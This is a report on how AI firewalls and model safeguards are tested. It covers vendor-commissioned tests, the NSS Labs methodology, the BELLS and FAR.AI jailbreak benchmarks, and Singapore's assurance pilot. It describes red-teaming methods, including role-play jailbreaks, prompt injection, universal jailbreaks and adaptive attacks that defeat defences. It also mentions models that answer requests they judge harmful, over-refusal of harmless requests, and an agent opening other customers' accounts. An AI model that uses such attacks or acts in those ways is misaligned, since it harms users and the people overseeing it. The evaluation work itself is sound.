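F5 calls its test "100% independent" on the grounds that it says it had no part in designing or running it. If so, F5 could not have chosen easy attacks or scored its own product. But the client in a commissioned test normally chooses the laboratory, the product and the timing, and may be able to decide whether anyone else sees the result. A vendor could fix its product after a bad result, commission another test and publish only the second result. The fixes would be real, but readers would not know how many tests it took.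 F5's pages contain no sign that it did this.

SecureIQLab's unpaid comparative test has some protection against such selection, because a product withdrawn after testing should still appear in the report with a label. A vendor could offer similar protection for a commissioned test by announcing it beforehand and promising to publish any result. Companies that pay for tests do sometimes publish unflattering results. Anthropic, for example, reported Apollo's 7% miss rate alongside Trajectory Labs' zero. A company that pays for tests and acts on the failures will probably have a safer product than one that avoids testing, but buyers should still treat a commissioned score as the best case that the vendor chose to show.

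### The NSS Labs methodology

NSS Labs, another commercial testing company, has written its own test plan for AI firewalls. It calls the products "AI Protection Systems". NSS Labs (2026) released the methodology on 28 April and invited comments from vendors and their customers until 15 May. It has eight dimensions:

- resistance to prompt injection
- prevention of data theft
- resilience under stress
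- accuracy in enforcing the customer's policies
- security of agents and their tool calls
- logging and auditability
- speed and capacity
- integration with different models

NSS Labs (2026) described seven dimensions in March and later added an eighth. The plan gives more weight to agents and speed than SecureIQLab's does. A bank whose chatbot can send email needs to know about both, because the chatbot acts as an agent and an accurate firewall could still delay every reply.

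NSS Labs plans to run hundreds of thousands of attack variations. As with F5's total, the number of distinct attacks would be more informative. NSS Labs also does not specify in its public summary whether it will report each product's false positive rate, though tests of policy accuracy would be a natural place to measure it.

Vendors do not get "full visibility" of the test cases in advance. Withholding cases makes it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test, but the phrase implies that vendors may see some of them. NSS Labs could show whether this matters by reporting separate scores for the cases vendors had seen and those they had not. A product that did much better on the cases its vendor had seen would probably do worse against new attacks.

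NSS Labs tests each product against its publicly documented features because it does not expect any vendor to support everything in the plan. This is a fair way to check whether a product does what its vendor claims, such as controlling tool calls, but the scores can mislead buyers who compare products. Suppose one vendor documents four of the eight dimensions and scores 99% on them, while another documents all eight and averages 95%. The first looks better, but it may offer no protection for the bank's email tool. Vendors would also have a reason to stop documenting features that scored badly. To prevent this, NSS Labs would have to show untested dimensions as prominently as the scores.

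NSS Labs intends to show where each product fits in a set of defences, rather than name a single winner, so that buyers can combine products with different strengths. This avoids the problem with SecureIQLab's combined score, where very different products can tie. It also suits vendors, because no product is ranked last. Separate results would help buyers only if weak results were as easy to find as strong ones.

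### Vendors as collaborators

F5, Amazon and Microsoft, which all sell AI firewalls, collaborated with NSS Labs on the two white papers that preceded the methodology. Vendors also influenced the methodology itself. NSS Labs says in *AI Security Is Moving Fast. Evaluation Isn't. That's a Problem* that it worked "behind the scenes" with the "major players" in the market to define the method, but it does not name them there. The lead partner, Keysight Technologies, makes test equipment and is helping to develop and run the programme. Unlike a firewall vendor, Keysight can benefit from more testing whichever products do well.

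Vendor involvement can bias a method even if every test in it is reasonable. A vendor that detects toxic language well but handles tool calls badly could argue for more tests of toxic language. Smaller competitors that took no part would then face a test designed around other companies' strengths. Rivalry between the vendors may correct some of this, since F5 has no reason to accept a test that favours Microsoft, but it won't correct a bias they all share. If all the vendors had high false positive rates, none of them would gain by asking NSS Labs to publish them.

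The case for involving vendors is that they know things a laboratory doesn't. F5 argued in *Setting the standard* that the three companies see attack patterns, failed deployments and unusual cases at many large customers. A laboratory working alone might write attacks that nobody uses and miss those that cause losses. Vendors can also point out when a tester has misconfigured a product, and only they can fix the faults the tester finds. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* reported that after NSS Labs found weaknesses in conventional network firewalls, Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet acknowledged the results, issued updates within a couple of weeks and scheduled retests.

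One of the white papers offers some evidence that vendors did not remove everything inconvenient to them. NSS Labs' *Evaluating enterprise AI security* says buyers should expect vendors to disclose their test methods, the limits of their coverage and their "false-positive tradeoffs". F5 helped develop it and hosts a copy on its website, but F5's public pages about its own test of AI Guardrails do not meet that standard.

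There is a convincing case for letting vendors supply attacks and correct technical mistakes. The case for letting them choose the final test cases, weight the results or decide what to publish is much weaker, because knowing about live attacks gives them no special claim to make those decisions. NSS Labs could accept attacks from vendors, name the companies that supplied them, and exclude a vendor's own attacks when testing its product. It could also involve banks and other customers, who are harmed when a firewall misses an attack or blocks a genuine request.

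NSS Labs says in *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* that it has begun testing AI Protection Systems, and it invites readers to propose products. It has promised final reports later in 2026. In late July, its website listed the AI methodology and a finished report on a Zscaler network security product, but no AI firewall results, and none appear to have come out since.

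## Public benchmarks: BELLS and the FAR.AI leaderboard

Neither SecureIQLab nor NSS Labs has published a comparison of AI firewalls, but non-profit researchers have published several. One of the first to cover commercial products was BELLS, from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested five products that check what users type, along with six general language models that they simply asked whether each text was harmful. The general models did better, and the paper recommends building filters on top of them.

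### How BELLS works

Mariaccia and colleagues sorted prompts by how harmful the request is and by whether the user asks directly or uses a jailbreak. Each combination tests something different:

| Request | Asked directly | Asked through a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | False alarms on ordinary use | Whether the filter reacts to the form alone |
| Borderline | How cautious the filter is | Whether its caution stays consistent |
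| Harmful | Whether it recognises plain harm | Whether it recognises disguised harm |

The direct prompts include 330 at each level of severity. The harmful ones cover 11 categories, from fraud to weapons of mass destruction, with 30 prompts in each. The researchers turned the direct prompts into more than 5,000 jailbreaks. Most of the harmful jailbreaks (3,557) wrap the request in a story or role. Another 548 alter how the text is written, and an attacking language model refined the remaining 60. Even after reweighting, the story and role jailbreaks carry about 70% of the weight in the jailbreak detection rate.

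The BELLS score combines three of the six cells:

score = ¼ (jailbreaks caught) + ¼ (direct harmful requests caught) + ½ (1 − false positive rate)

A filter that blocks everything or nothing gets 0.5. The score leaves out borderline requests and benign requests written as jailbreaks, because people disagree about what a filter should do with them.

| System | Jailbreaks caught | Direct harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Score |
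|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best general model) | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large (worst general model) | 64.4% | 87.0% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 54.9% | 23.6% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

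The table in the paper reverses the headings of the two detection columns, but only the order shown here fits the paper's results for each harm category. Lakera Guard is a commercial service, and the other four products are open source.

LLM Guard caught four in five jailbreaks but only about one in 500 direct requests for something harmful. It evidently detects the form of a jailbreak rather than the content of the request. The gap arises partly because the test includes requests that some products weren't built to catch. Meta, for example, built Prompt Guard to detect attempts to override instructions, and a plain question about bomb-making doesn't do that. Mariaccia and colleagues counter that a filter in real use will receive both kinds of request. A bank that buys a jailbreak detector would therefore need a separate content filter.

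The ranking makes the comparison look more one-sided than it is. NeMo, the best of the five products, was itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with an elaborate prompt. Its score has a margin of ±0.075, so it could have ranked below Mistral Large by chance. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling, although two human experts then reviewed the borderline and harmful prompts.

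The researchers also found that a model can answer a request even though it classifies that request as harmful when asked separately to judge it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. An extra check before the model answers could therefore help, even if the same model does the checking.

### Are specialised filters poor value?

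The "bitter lesson" in the paper's title is the idea in AI research that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025 and did not compare the systems' cost or speed, so a buyer should not infer from the results that specialised filters are a waste of money.

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) measured both, along with the two error rates, for 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three works for a vendor of these filters, and the UK government's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant. Their results are mixed, and the paper revises the earlier conclusion, which Mariaccia helped write. The table shows some of the leading systems for each task.

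| Task and system | Type | Caught | Harmless flagged | Seconds per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful requests* | | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $129 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $64 |
| *Jailbreaks* | | | | | |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1,049 |
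| Grok 4.1 Fast | General | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 | $97 |
| *Prompt injections* | | | | | |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $136 |

For plain harmful requests, the best specialised filters catch as much as the best general models and are several times faster, so the inference is wrong in this case. Qwen3Guard would also be much cheaper for an operator that processed prompts in batches, at about $4 per million.

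The general models have an advantage on jailbreaks, because every dedicated detector flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. These prompts were harmless requests written as jailbreaks, which few ordinary customers would send. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of them, but that figure greatly overstates the trouble it would cause a bank, which might not mind blocking someone who asks about opening hours this way. Lakera Guard also flagged 20.3% of ordinary harmless requests, which is still far too many.

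The bank's chatbot reads documents and can send email, so prompt injection is probably the most important attack for it to detect. The two systems that detected it best were both dedicated detectors. Their lead over the general models may be smaller than it looks, because Waibl and colleagues asked those models whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained planted instructions. They acknowledge that a better question might have helped. Wording mattered in another part of the study, where a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2 did worse with longer prompts.

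Cost alone would rarely determine a bank's choice, since even GPT-5.2 costs about a tenth of a cent per check. Delay is a bigger problem, because an agent that reads ten tool outputs one after another would wait more than 12 seconds for GPT-5.2 to check them all, compared with about two seconds for PIGuard.

Newer general models did not reliably catch more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%, fewer than GPT-5.2, though it also raised fewer false alarms. This is evidence against the 2025 claim that detection depends mainly on a model's general ability. For most operators, it makes sense to run a specialised filter on every message and have a general model review the doubtful ones if the delay is acceptable.

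### Over-blocking

Harmless prompts can contain words that are common in injections, such as "ignore" in "please ignore my last message, I've found my card." NotInject, a test set from *InjecGuard* (2024), consists entirely of such prompts. Each of the four open-source detectors in the original comparison wrongly flagged at least 40% of them. The paper also introduced a rival detector that did much better, so its authors had a reason to choose a test that the existing detectors would fail.

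Newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) breaks down their false positives by the number of suspicious words in the prompt:

| Filter | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A fourth filter, Granite, rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three. These products mainly look for harmful content, so they should be less likely than an injection detector to react to a word like "ignore". The figures therefore don't prove that injection detectors have improved as much.

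ShieldGemma's perfect record shows why a test of false alarms is not enough by itself. In BELLS-O, a small version of ShieldGemma flagged no harmless requests but caught only 18.3% of the harmful ones. A Granite filter caught 93.1% of the harmful requests and flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones, but its NotInject result suggests that it would flag more harmless requests if they contained suspicious words.

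Even BELLS-O has too few harmless prompts to show whether a filter is usable. Qwen3Guard flagged none of 300, which is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if one prompt in a thousand were an attack, only about 7% of alerts would be for real attacks.

Some benchmarks measure both kinds of error in the models themselves. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs gives each model one score for harmful answers and another for refusing harmless requests. But it ranks models by the first score, so a model that refuses too many harmless requests can still rank first.

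### Why test sets age

Vendors can accidentally train on a public test set, because they collect training data from the web and from public datasets, which may include the test prompts. The filter's score then rises without any improvement against new attacks. The two injection sets in BELLS-O have been public since 2023 and 2024, so PIGuard and Lakera Guard may lead partly because they were trained on those prompts.

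A test set can also favour one model by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model caught about 97%, well ahead of the rest. Waibl and colleagues suspected the test favoured it, because another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After they had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially.

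The usual remedy is to keep the prompts private. Mariaccia and colleagues withheld most of the 2025 set to prevent misuse and gaming, and Waibl and colleagues release theirs only to people who request access. But this makes it harder for outsiders to check the labels. The prompts also may not stay private, because a tester has to send them to each cloud service, and the vendor could keep a copy. A benchmark that runs for years therefore also needs new prompts.

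Testing with new prompts of the same kinds would still not reproduce an attacker who studies the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. BELLS-O deliberately excludes attacks tuned against a particular system, so its detection rates measure performance against attackers who don't adapt. Even without adaptation, more than half of the examples using one long-known kind of disguise got past 17 of the 19 systems tested on them.

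### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat a developer's safeguards for its own model. These safeguards include training the model to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker who finds one can reuse it. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that experts helped design. They ran every attack against each of four models, in five domains that included chemical, biological and cyber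 threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

For cyber threats alone, the cost for Grok 4.5 was only $24.

The dollar figures are based on the random search, so they apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but no particular skill. Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks from about 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5, and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A skilled attacker would therefore probably spend much less than the table suggests.

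The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead describes the $14,200 for the other two models as a statistical lower bound, calculated from a search that found nothing. A longer search that still found nothing would have raised this bound, so the two models' true costs could differ widely. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak "is not certified secure".

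### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, at the same time. The standard defines a set of common jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that every frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least some developers already defend against in live products, so a developer that fails can't argue that the defence doesn't exist. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

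This standard is more demanding than the OWASP, NIST and ISO documents because they leave the choice of attacks to the tester. It is also easier to prepare for, because the techniques are public and a developer could train its filters on those combinations without much improving protection against others. FAR.AI plans to make the standard stricter as attacks change, which would help if it does so often.

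A more serious problem is that FAR.AI's announcement sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. A developer could presumably meet the standard by refusing every question about chemistry, including those from teachers and pharmacists. A government that made the standard a condition of purchase should also test models on harmless questions from the same fields.

FAR.AI's standard also has a competitor. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, on the grounds that there is no agreed way to judge or compare these safeguards.

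### Results since July

FAR.AI promised to keep its leaderboard current, but in November *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the results for the first four models. All four developers have released newer models. The ranking may have changed, since the two developers that did badly had a public reason to fix their safeguards and a list of attacks to start with.

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has tested some of the newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Its main measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, so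 they don't show whether Google has closed the gap. They also understate what a patient attacker could do. Gray Swan found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The ranking was quite different for indirect prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. For a bank choosing a model for an agent, this result is more relevant than the one for chemical weapons.

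Gray Swan (2026) says it funds its public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers and created 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, so it has business ties to companies it ranks. Nvidia came last on that test, which suggests that the partnership did not get it a good result there.

### Cost-to-defeat and block rate

Block rate, the share of attacks that a system stops, can hide whether the few that succeed can be reused across many harmful requests. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on two hypothetical models, using each attack with the same 100 harmful requests. Model A stops 999 of the attacks on every request, but the last one works on all 100. On Model B, every attack works on five requests.

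| | Block rate | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.9% | 1 |
| Model B | 95% | 0 |

Block rate and FAR.AI's method each miss a weakness, so neither is enough by itself. Model A has the better block rate, but anyone who finds the one successful attack can get whatever they want from it. FAR.AI's method would expose that weakness but miss the one in Model B, where an attacker who needed the answer to just one question might get it after about 20 attacks.

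Cost is useful because people can compare it with an attacker's budget and potential gain. It also accounts for repeated attempts, whereas readers have to work out their effect from a block rate. But the figure depends on more than the safeguards. A model would become cheaper to attack if its developer halved the price of using it or if attack software improved, even if the safeguards stayed the same. And once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the cost to everyone else is close to zero until the developer fixes it.

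Some testers instead measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak, which does not depend on the price of the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. The institute's testers eventually broke every system they tried. Time is an imperfect measure because a jailbreak that takes one expert seven hours may take another expert only two.

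The money and time an attack takes don't measure how much harm it makes possible if it succeeds. A jailbreak that costs $58 matters little if the answers are no better than what a search engine would find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a rating system that addresses this for cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The gain in capability counts most. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

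FAR.AI's results are of limited use to the bank, which worries mainly about customer data, not chemical weapons. But the bank could borrow the method by paying a tester to find out how much it costs to make the chatbot reveal another customer's statement with the firewall on. If the attack costs $300 and a criminal could sell the data for $3,000, the bank has a problem regardless of the firewall's block rate. The bank would still have to measure false alarms separately, because the cost of an attack does not reflect how often the firewall blocks legitimate customers.

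## Singapore's assurance pilot: outside testers and applications in use

BELLS and FAR.AI's leaderboard send the same prompts to every product. A bank also needs to know whether its chatbot quotes the right fee from the bank's documents, which no public benchmark covers. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in which outside firms tested individual applications of this kind. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the country's media and technology regulator.

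The pilot involved 17 deployers (organisations that had built or adopted a generative AI application) and 16 testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half of these 33 organisations were based in Singapore. One testing firm, Ragas, only gave advice, and two applications had two testers each. The rules required a tester from outside the company that built or deployed the application. The application had to be live or intended for release, and the firms had to test how it performed rather than check its paperwork.

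Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff, and 12 kept a person in the workflow. Employees could therefore still catch mistakes in most of the pilot's applications, which is harder with a chatbot that answers a bank's customers directly.

### Testing an application instead of a model

A tester can ask every model the same questions, but a test of an application has to start from the application's purpose. The testing firm Resaro says in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass tests for hallucinations (made-up statements) in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompts and the subject matter.

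Deciding what to test took much of the pilot's time. The foundation counts 15 applications for which inaccuracy was a priority, nine each for breaches of industry rules and for unsafe content, and only three for security. Putting attacks first, as firewall vendors do, makes less sense for a tool that only trusted employees use. Some deployers, such as Standard Chartered, began with a full list of AI risks and rated each one, while others, such as Changi Airport, began with what would matter most to the people affected. The foundation found the second approach faster, though a deployer may later have to justify what it left out.

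Each risk then needs a measure. The airport's testers counted false refusals, which are questions the chatbot declined even though they were within its scope and its documents contained the answer. For MIND Interview's tool, which screens job candidates, testers compared results by sex and race.

Measures with familiar names can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source documents support an answer, or only that they don't contradict it. If the bank's chatbot invented a fee waiver that no document mentions, its answer would fail under the first definition but could pass under the second.

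Test data caused the most trouble. Thirteen of the 17 teams had difficulty finding or generating suitable data, because real records were confidential, lacked correct answers to compare with, or didn't exist yet. To test the airport's chatbot, Guardrails AI worked with business staff to invent types of traveller, then had a language model write many questions those travellers might ask. A second firm, PRISM Eval, sent the chatbot thousands of adversarial messages.

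Most testers used only a few hundred cases, which is too few to find rare faults. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 independent prompts. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI puts the number at about 10,000 in AI Verify Foundation's report, but that many would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63).

An outside tester can also examine the steps inside an application, if the deployer allows it. Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes last year's fee. Either the document search returned an old page or the model misread the right one, and the final answer doesn't show which. QuantPi therefore measured the search step of an investment research assistant separately. Advai improved its attacks on a fact-checking service by using its knowledge of how the service passed work from one step to the next. In four of the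 17 cases, the application did not record its intermediate steps in enough detail for this kind of testing.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had a tool that used a version of Anthropic's Claude to read reports of colonoscopies (examinations of the large bowel) and the laboratory reports on any tissue removed. The tool extracted the main findings and used US guidelines to recommend when the patient should next be examined. The hospital hoped to eventually use it without a person checking every summary, but a wrong recommendation could leave a patient waiting too long for the next examination.

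Before the pilot, the hospital had scored the summaries with an off-the-shelf quality measure. Such a measure may give every claim in the source equal weight, so that leaving out the number of polyps (growths in the bowel) lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail. The hospital also doubted that the score matched its doctors' judgement.

SoftServe, a software consultancy, replaced the single score with separate checks, which AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes. The hospital first changed the tool's prompt so that it listed eight key facts in a fixed format. Hospital staff and medical experts prepared the correct answers for about 100 anonymised past reports. SoftServe then wrote the guidelines as rules in ordinary program code and checked:

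- whether the eight facts matched the experts' answers
- whether the recommendation matched the experts' recommendation
- whether the facts were consistent with each other, so that a report with no adenomas (a type of polyp) gave no size for the largest one
- whether the recommendation followed from the tool's own facts under the guidelines

These checks separate misreadings from errors in applying the guidelines. If the tool read an 8-millimetre polyp as 18 millimetres but then applied the guidelines correctly, it would fail the first check and pass the last. The code could compare the values directly, so no language model had to judge the result.

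The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential but released some other results. The tool sometimes made the right recommendation from a wrong fact, which can happen when several medical findings each call for the same follow-up. A tester who checked only the recommendation would miss the error, and a similar error could lead to a wrong recommendation for a later patient. SoftServe's test code also did not cover some unusual cases.

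The test could not establish by itself that extracting the facts one at a time was more accurate than extracting all eight at once, though the case study suggests it was significantly more accurate. The hospital's tool extracted all eight at once, and the test counted the reference answers, which came from the one-at-a-time method, as correct.

The case study records only one change to the tool, the new output format. It proposes others, such as quoting the source text beside each fact, giving the model examples of medical abbreviations, and sending cases to a doctor when the model reports low confidence. The last would need its own test, since a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

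A sample of 100 reports is also small for a tool meant to run unchecked. Even if the tool had made no mistakes, its true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With five mistakes, it could be from about 2% to 11%. SoftServe acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports.

### Standard Chartered's draft emails

Standard Chartered's tool drafts emails for relationship managers to send to wealthy clients. It combines a client's data and investment preferences with the bank's recommendations and market views. The bank and its tester, the accounting and consulting firm PwC, worried that the emails might contain false statements or breach internal policy, for example by promising a return.

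Program code can't easily check a whole email, so PwC relied mainly on a language model as judge. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes the method. The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles with two drafts for each, and the two companies then created more, including unusual cases. The judge checked accuracy by comparing each draft with the data behind it and looking for contradictions and unsupported claims. To assess completeness, coherence, engagement and internal compliance, PwC turned the tool's system prompt into a list of requirements and had the judge decide which ones each draft met.

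The list makes "compliant" specific enough to test. But it comes from the tool's own instructions, so it cannot reveal a rule the bank forgot to include. If the instructions didn't forbid promising returns, a draft that promised them could meet every requirement on the list. A compliance officer would have to check the list against the bank's policy.

To test robustness, PwC had the tool write several drafts from the same data and calculated their cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1 that is higher when two texts are closer in content. A high score shows that the tool is consistent, though it could be making the same mistake every time. Two drafts that differ only in a percentage could also score close to 1, even if one of the percentages is wrong.

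Bank staff ran the tool and passed the drafts to PwC. This is easier to arrange than giving an outsider access to a bank's systems, but without its own access, PwC had to trust that it had received every draft. Nothing suggests that the bank withheld any.

The findings are confidential. The case study does not mention any changes the bank made because of them, only that they provide a foundation for developing the tool further.

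### Checking the judge

Testers used language models as judges for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications (the AI Verify Foundation gives both figures). A judge can assess thousands of answers for qualities that fixed rules miss, such as whether a summary is complete, but it can also be consistently wrong. To guard against this, testers usually calibrate the judge. Human experts score some of the same answers, and the tester adjusts the judge's instructions until its verdicts are close enough to theirs. PwC compared its judge with experts on a subset of the emails but did not publish how often they agreed.

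A high rate of agreement would not be enough anyway. Suppose 2% of the bank's drafts contain a serious error. A judge that approved every draft would agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch nothing. The tester therefore needs the judge's detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* separately, just as for a firewall. If the judge flags a share *r* of all drafts, the true share with errors is roughly:

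(*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

A judge that catches 90% of bad drafts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would flag 6.7% of drafts in this example, more than three times the true error rate. The formula corrects the estimate to 2%, as long as *d* and *f* are accurate. *d* is harder to measure than *f*, because a random sample of 100 drafts would contain only about two bad ones. The experts would also need to review a batch with many known faults.

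Ragas's co-founder, Shahul E.S., recommends in the same report that experts give a reason with each verdict, because a "fail" alone does not show how to improve the judge. Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge may be biased if its model is from the same family as the application's, although PwC had not seen this in its own work. Expert time is the main constraint. The foundation found that teams underestimated how much they would need, and staff at the hospital were too busy to label new answers after every small change.

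### Private results and willing participants

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, because they could learn about faults without revealing them to a regulator's subsidiary. The published case studies describe methods, sample sizes, working hours and general lessons. The companies in the three health and finance cases below released no scores.

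| Application | Test material | Working hours | Scores published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital's summaries | About 100 past reports | About 30 in total | None |
| Standard Chartered's emails | 20 invented profiles, later extended | 100 by the bank, 520 by PwC | None |
| Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant | 400 case summaries and 300 queries | 30 by Tookitaki, 120 by Resaro | None |

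Tookitaki's assistant summarises suspicious transactions for investigators and answers their questions. In AI Verify Foundation's *Tookitaki X Resaro* (2025), Resaro explains that it checked how many of the facts the assistant stated were correct and how many of the required facts it included. Resaro used English and Mandarin cases and deliberately added typing errors or impossible values, such as negative ages, to some records. It also tried to get the assistant to break policy, for example by requesting another customer's personal data. All the cases were synthetic because Tookitaki had no client data from live use to provide.

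Without scores, readers cannot check what the companies later claimed. Resaro wrote on its website that its testing helped "confirm governance controls were airtight". But only some of the 300 queries were attempts at misuse, and even a perfect record on those would not prove that the controls were airtight. PwC UK's *Building trust in AI* says the findings about Standard Chartered's tool were "published in a report", but the case study that PwC prepared with the bank calls them confidential. PwC may have meant that the general lessons were published.

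The pilot also can't show how common failures are in generative AI applications. The companies volunteered, and may have been unusually careful or worried. Each deployer chose which risks to test, and the testers used different measures, so even a full set of scores would not combine into one failure rate. The foundation could have collected anonymous counts of tests and failures, which would at least have shown what the 17 teams found. An estimate for the wider market would require testing randomly chosen applications in a comparable way.

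The testers benefited from working closely with their clients. SoftServe could not have built its checks without the hospital's experts, and PwC needed the bank's system prompt. But the client could also influence which cases the tester sees and how the tester defines success. A tester could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by letting the client explain the application and agree on the measures, then selecting the test cases itself, for instance at random from the hospital's archive.

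The pilot gives better evidence about feasibility. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. PwC's model costs were only a few hundred dollars, but the bank and PwC spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before testing could begin. For a bank planning such a test, lawyers' and experts' time is likely to be a bigger concern than computing costs.

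### From the pilot to accredited testers

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers. The two parties agree commercial terms with each other and have three months to finish the test and a case study, which the foundation publishes. The pilot showed that a case study can explain a test in detail without giving its result.

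IMDA also used the pilot's lessons in voluntary guidelines. It released a draft in May 2025 and, after comments from more than 60 companies, published the final version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts. The final version added bias in decision-making, as AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* shows. In April 2026 Singapore drew on this work when it proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, the planned international standard for testing generative AI, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

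A second starter kit, for AI agents, followed on 14 October 2026. Only three of the pilot's applications had used a language model to direct an agent. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the new kit calls for testing every step an agent takes to reach its answer, including the tools it uses and the information it opens. For example, if the bank's chatbot looked through three other customers' accounts before emailing a customer the correct statement, a test of the email alone would miss the improper access.

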